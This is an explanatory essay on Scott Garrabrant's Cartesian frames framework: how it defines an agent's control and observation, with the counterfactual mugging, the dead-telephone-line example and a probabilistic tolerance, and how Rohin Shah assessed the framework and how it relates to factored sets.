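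Even a percept that arrives before every action can fail the test. In Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging", a reliable predictor tosses a coin and tells the agent the result. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for a small sum. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent a large sum, but only if the agent would have paid on tails.

| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| **would pay** | heads, rewarded | tails, pays |
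| **would refuse** | heads, not rewarded | tails, refuses |

This has the form of the blind umbrella frame. To observe the coin, the agent would need four rows, including one in which it gets the reward on heads and refuses to pay on tails. The predictor makes that combination impossible. In a model with fixed inputs, the result of the toss would be an ordinary percept, but in the frame it is not observable, because what the agent does after hearing "tails" also affects the outcome when the coin lands heads.

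### Mouth movements and words

In Garrabrant's speaker example, the worlds can record both the speaker's mouth movements and the words. Suppose somebody says "yes" or "no" on the telephone, and the line may be dead.

| | line works | line dead |
|---|---|---|
| **say "yes"** | lips form "yes", listener hears "yes" | lips form "yes", listener hears nothing |
| **say "no"** | lips form "no", listener hears "no" | lips form "no", listener hears nothing |

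The speaker controls whether their lips form "yes". They can prevent the listener from hearing "yes" but cannot ensure it, because the line may be dead. The frame represents the dead line as its second column, and if the modeller deletes that column, the speaker controls both facts. A modeller who instead defined the output as the word the listener hears would have no output to record when the line was dead, and would have to move the boundary back to the lips.

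Suppose one modeller records a speaker's lips and words, and another records only the words. If they start from the same options and environments, they will agree about the speaker's control over the words, because coarsening the worlds does not affect control. They may still disagree about what the speaker can observe.

The results still depend on which worlds, rows and columns the modeller lists. In the misty-window example, adding the weather's appearance to each world makes "it looks like rain" observable, but the actual weather remains unobservable.

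### Which options are basic

In the sighted frame, Garrabrant treats "always carry" as no more basic than "carry only in rain", and a symmetry in the table supports this. Swapping the worlds us and ns throughout the table turns the row u, which contains ur and us, into the row u↔r, which contains ur and ns, and turns u↔r into u. The other two rows also change places. The table still has the same rows, so no definition that uses only the pattern of the table can make u more basic than u↔r.

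The same exchange turns the blind frame into a different frame, whose rows are "match the rain" and "match the sun". The person without a window can carry an umbrella but cannot reliably match the weather, and this difference appears in the table.

The four worlds do not include details of how the person carries out a policy, such as the extra step of looking outside in order to match the weather.

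Garrabrant's later theory of finite factored sets brings back a ranking. In an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan (2021), he said that the factors act as a "preferred basis" for describing the possibilities. If the factors are the digits of a binary string, whether the first two digits match is built up from those digits. He called this "a choice of what comes first", so the ranking comes from the factorization, not from the set of possibilities alone.

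### Freedom to choose

A reader of the first post asked where the agent's freedom lies, if freedom means not being completely constrained by prior causes. The framework does not explain this freedom, because it assumes that the agent can choose any row. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the posts in his Alignment Newsletter, accepts that one cannot apply a frame directly to deterministic physical laws. A frame describes agency "from the inside", so it suits a part of the world one is already modelling as capable of choice.

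The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* also argues that decision theory already treats acts as basic and evaluates them, whereas frames are a tool for studying the acts themselves. On this view, the assumption of free choice is no more troubling for frames than for the rest of decision theory.

This is a good reply for an agent deciding what to do, but it is less helpful to an outsider who wants to know what a physical device observes. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. If the only row is its actual wiring, the thermostat controls nothing and observes everything vacuously. If the rows are the four ways someone could have wired it, the table has the form of the sighted frame, and the thermostat observes the temperature and controls whether the heating suits the temperature. The device is the same in both cases, but the answers differ because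 the outsider assumed different things about what it could have done. The definitions do not determine which assumptions are right.

Shah illustrates this freedom in applying frames with the Earth's atmosphere, which "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets may or may not melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral, and it can prevent a hot world, but it controls nothing. Shah picked the example because nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. The calculation still works, so a sensible result is not evidence that whatever is in the rows is an agent. He also warns readers not to expect the theory to explain how to find agents inside a neural network.

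Garrabrant sees this generality as an advantage. He told Filan that in the later theory he aims partly to avoid deciding what counts as an agent, and that it is useful for definitions such as "subagent" and "observes" to apply to things nobody considers agents.

### One missing policy

Shah calls observability "very black-or-white", because an agent missing just one conditional policy does not observe the fact in question. He explains observability with a neural network that "chooses" its parameters. Intuitively, the network's outputs can depend on its inputs in any way.

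This is only an idealisation for real networks. Suppose a network receives a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels and answers yes or no. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images. To observe which image it has received, the network would need a policy for every way of assigning answers to images, and there are 2 to the power 2⁷⁸⁴ of these. A network with P parameters of 32 bits each has at most 2³²ᴾ settings, so P would have to be at least 2⁷⁷⁹, which is far more than any physical network has. So a network that classifies images very well still does not fully observe its input by Garrabrant's definition.

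Scoring an agent by the share of the required rows that it has does not solve this problem. The blind person has two of the four rows needed to observe the weather, and the person at the misty window has four of eight. Both score one half, although only the second can respond to the weather.

The best defence of the strict definition is still that an agent that meets it can freely combine the facts it observes, while an agent with gaps in its policies may not be able to.

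Models with a fixed interface can deal with limited agents in another way. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) allows for agents limited by their policy class, their bodies or their choices. It has two models of the environment, one unrestricted and one restricted. The unrestricted model covers every sequence of actions, while the restricted model makes no ordinary prediction for actions that the agent never takes. A missing policy narrows the range of predictions, but the observation channel remains an observation channel. However, the modeller has to specify the channel first, which Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

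### Approximate boundaries

Garrabrant hoped that deriving inputs and outputs from something simpler would make them easier to approximate, and so less sensitive to the exact boundary between agent and environment. The posts give reasons for this hope but do not develop an approximate theory. The current definitions are fragile; for example, a single column in which the telephone line is dead removes the speaker's control over what the listener hears, however rarely the line fails.

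If we assume that the line works, the agent has control again, as in the meteor example, but only because the modeller has decided that a failure of the line does not matter. A user of the standard model makes the same kind of decision when drawing a clean boundary.

A graded theory would probably need probabilities. *Cartesian Frames* leaves to future work how a probability measure over environments would interact with the rest of the framework. A simple version might assign each column a probability and use a tolerance t. An agent would then approximately ensure S if some row gives worlds in S with probability at least 1 − t, and approximately prevent S if some row avoids S with at least that probability. It would approximately observe S if, for any a₀ and a₁, some row follows "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁" in columns with total probability at least 1 − t. If the line fails 1% of the time,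 the speaker controls what the listener hears to within a tolerance of 1%.

Garrabrant's theorem that no agent both controls and observes a fact still holds after this change when t is below one third. Suppose a₁ approximately ensures S and a₀ approximately prevents it. Both succeed in a set of mixed columns with total probability at least 1 − 2t. No row can follow the policy "if S, do a₀; otherwise, do a₁" in any of these columns. Every row therefore fails to follow this policy with probability at least 1 − 2t, which is greater than t because t is below one third.

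However, this version makes rare facts too easy to observe. If it rains on 1% of days, the blind person approximately observes rain at a tolerance of 1%, because following a₁ every day is correct on the other 99%. One could require a low error rate on rainy days and on sunny days separately, but would then have to recheck which of Garrabrant's results still hold.

### Facts that logic settles

A frame begins with a fixed set of possible worlds. This works well for the weather, which could turn out either way, but not for mathematical facts the agent has not yet worked out. An example is a bet on whether some distant digit of π is even, where the worlds record only whether the person betting wins.

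| | digit is even | digit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| **bet on even** | win | lose |
| **bet on odd** | lose | win |

The person controls nothing here, which seems right for someone who has no idea what the digit is. But one column describes a mathematical impossibility. If we delete it, the remaining column contains a win and a loss, so the person can ensure either outcome. The frame then gives them control over the bet, even though they do not know how to win it.

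The natural reply is to keep both columns and treat them as the possibilities the person has not yet ruled out. That gives a sensible answer in this case, but the modeller still needs a rule for which impossibilities to include and a way to update the table as the person calculates. Garrabrant's sequence of times does not provide a way to update it, because the sequence never removes a world.

Garrabrant himself describes frames as a very "updateless" way of thinking, since they rely on possible worlds that never come about, and he worries that logical uncertainty does not fit well with this approach. He thinks factored sets come closer to showing which logical facts depend on which others, but are still far from ready to do this.

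### Shah's assessment and later work

Shah views the framework favourably. He writes that people in AI safety had long discussed where to draw the boundary around an agent, but had no good way to formalise the question. Frames let them compare different boundaries over the same set of worlds.

His example is a button that Alice and Bob can each press. If the worlds record only whether somebody presses it, Alice can ensure that the button is pressed but cannot prevent it, because Bob may press it. As a team, Alice and Bob control whether it is pressed. Their two separate frames do not determine the team's frame in this case, since a third person might also be able to press the button. The separate frames do determine the team's frame if the worlds record who pressed the button.

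Shah also likes the idea that observing a fact means being able to base decisions on it. He had not previously seen the point that the environment must have all the control over an observable fact.

He judges a foundational theory partly by whether he can explain its main results without difficult notation, and he thinks the posts do very well on this test. He skipped most of the proofs and could still reconstruct convincing arguments for many of the theorems. This is good evidence that the ideas are clear, but it does not show that they help solve a problem outside the theory.

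The exception was the general definition of a subagent, which Shah found so unintuitive that he left it out of his summary. It uses a frame called ⊥, whose agent picks a world. The agent of C is a subagent of the agent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be written as a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. Each column of C corresponds to a morphism from C to ⊥, so in every situation C's agent faces, it must affect the world through D's agent. Garrabrant told Filan that this definition was opaque but very short, and that he justified it partly by showing that it agrees with a more intuitive one.

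Garrabrant has since proposed a replacement for his definition of observation, using factored sets. An agent observes that a fact holds if its choice is independent of whether the fact holds and, when the fact does not hold, its choice has no effect on anything it cares about. To observe the answer to a question, the agent must divide into subagents that each observe one possible answer. This carries over the updateless definition from Cartesian frames. Under both definitions, the agent in the counterfactual mugging does not observe the coin, because its choice to pay on tails matters on heads. Some of the old difficulties also remain, since independence is still all or nothing and an agent with one option still observes everything.

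Shah's later newsletter on factored sets describes applying them to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, as future work. Garrabrant's post *Boundaries vs Frames* compares two ways to separate an agent from its environment. A boundary sorts the objects in the world into inside and outside, while a frame factors the possible states of the world into two independent parts. Every boundary can be recast as a frame, but the reverse is not true.

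In the discussion of *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant says he cares more about developing factored sets than Cartesian frames. He concedes that factored sets are wrong in one respect, because they cannot express the direction in which two things are entangled.
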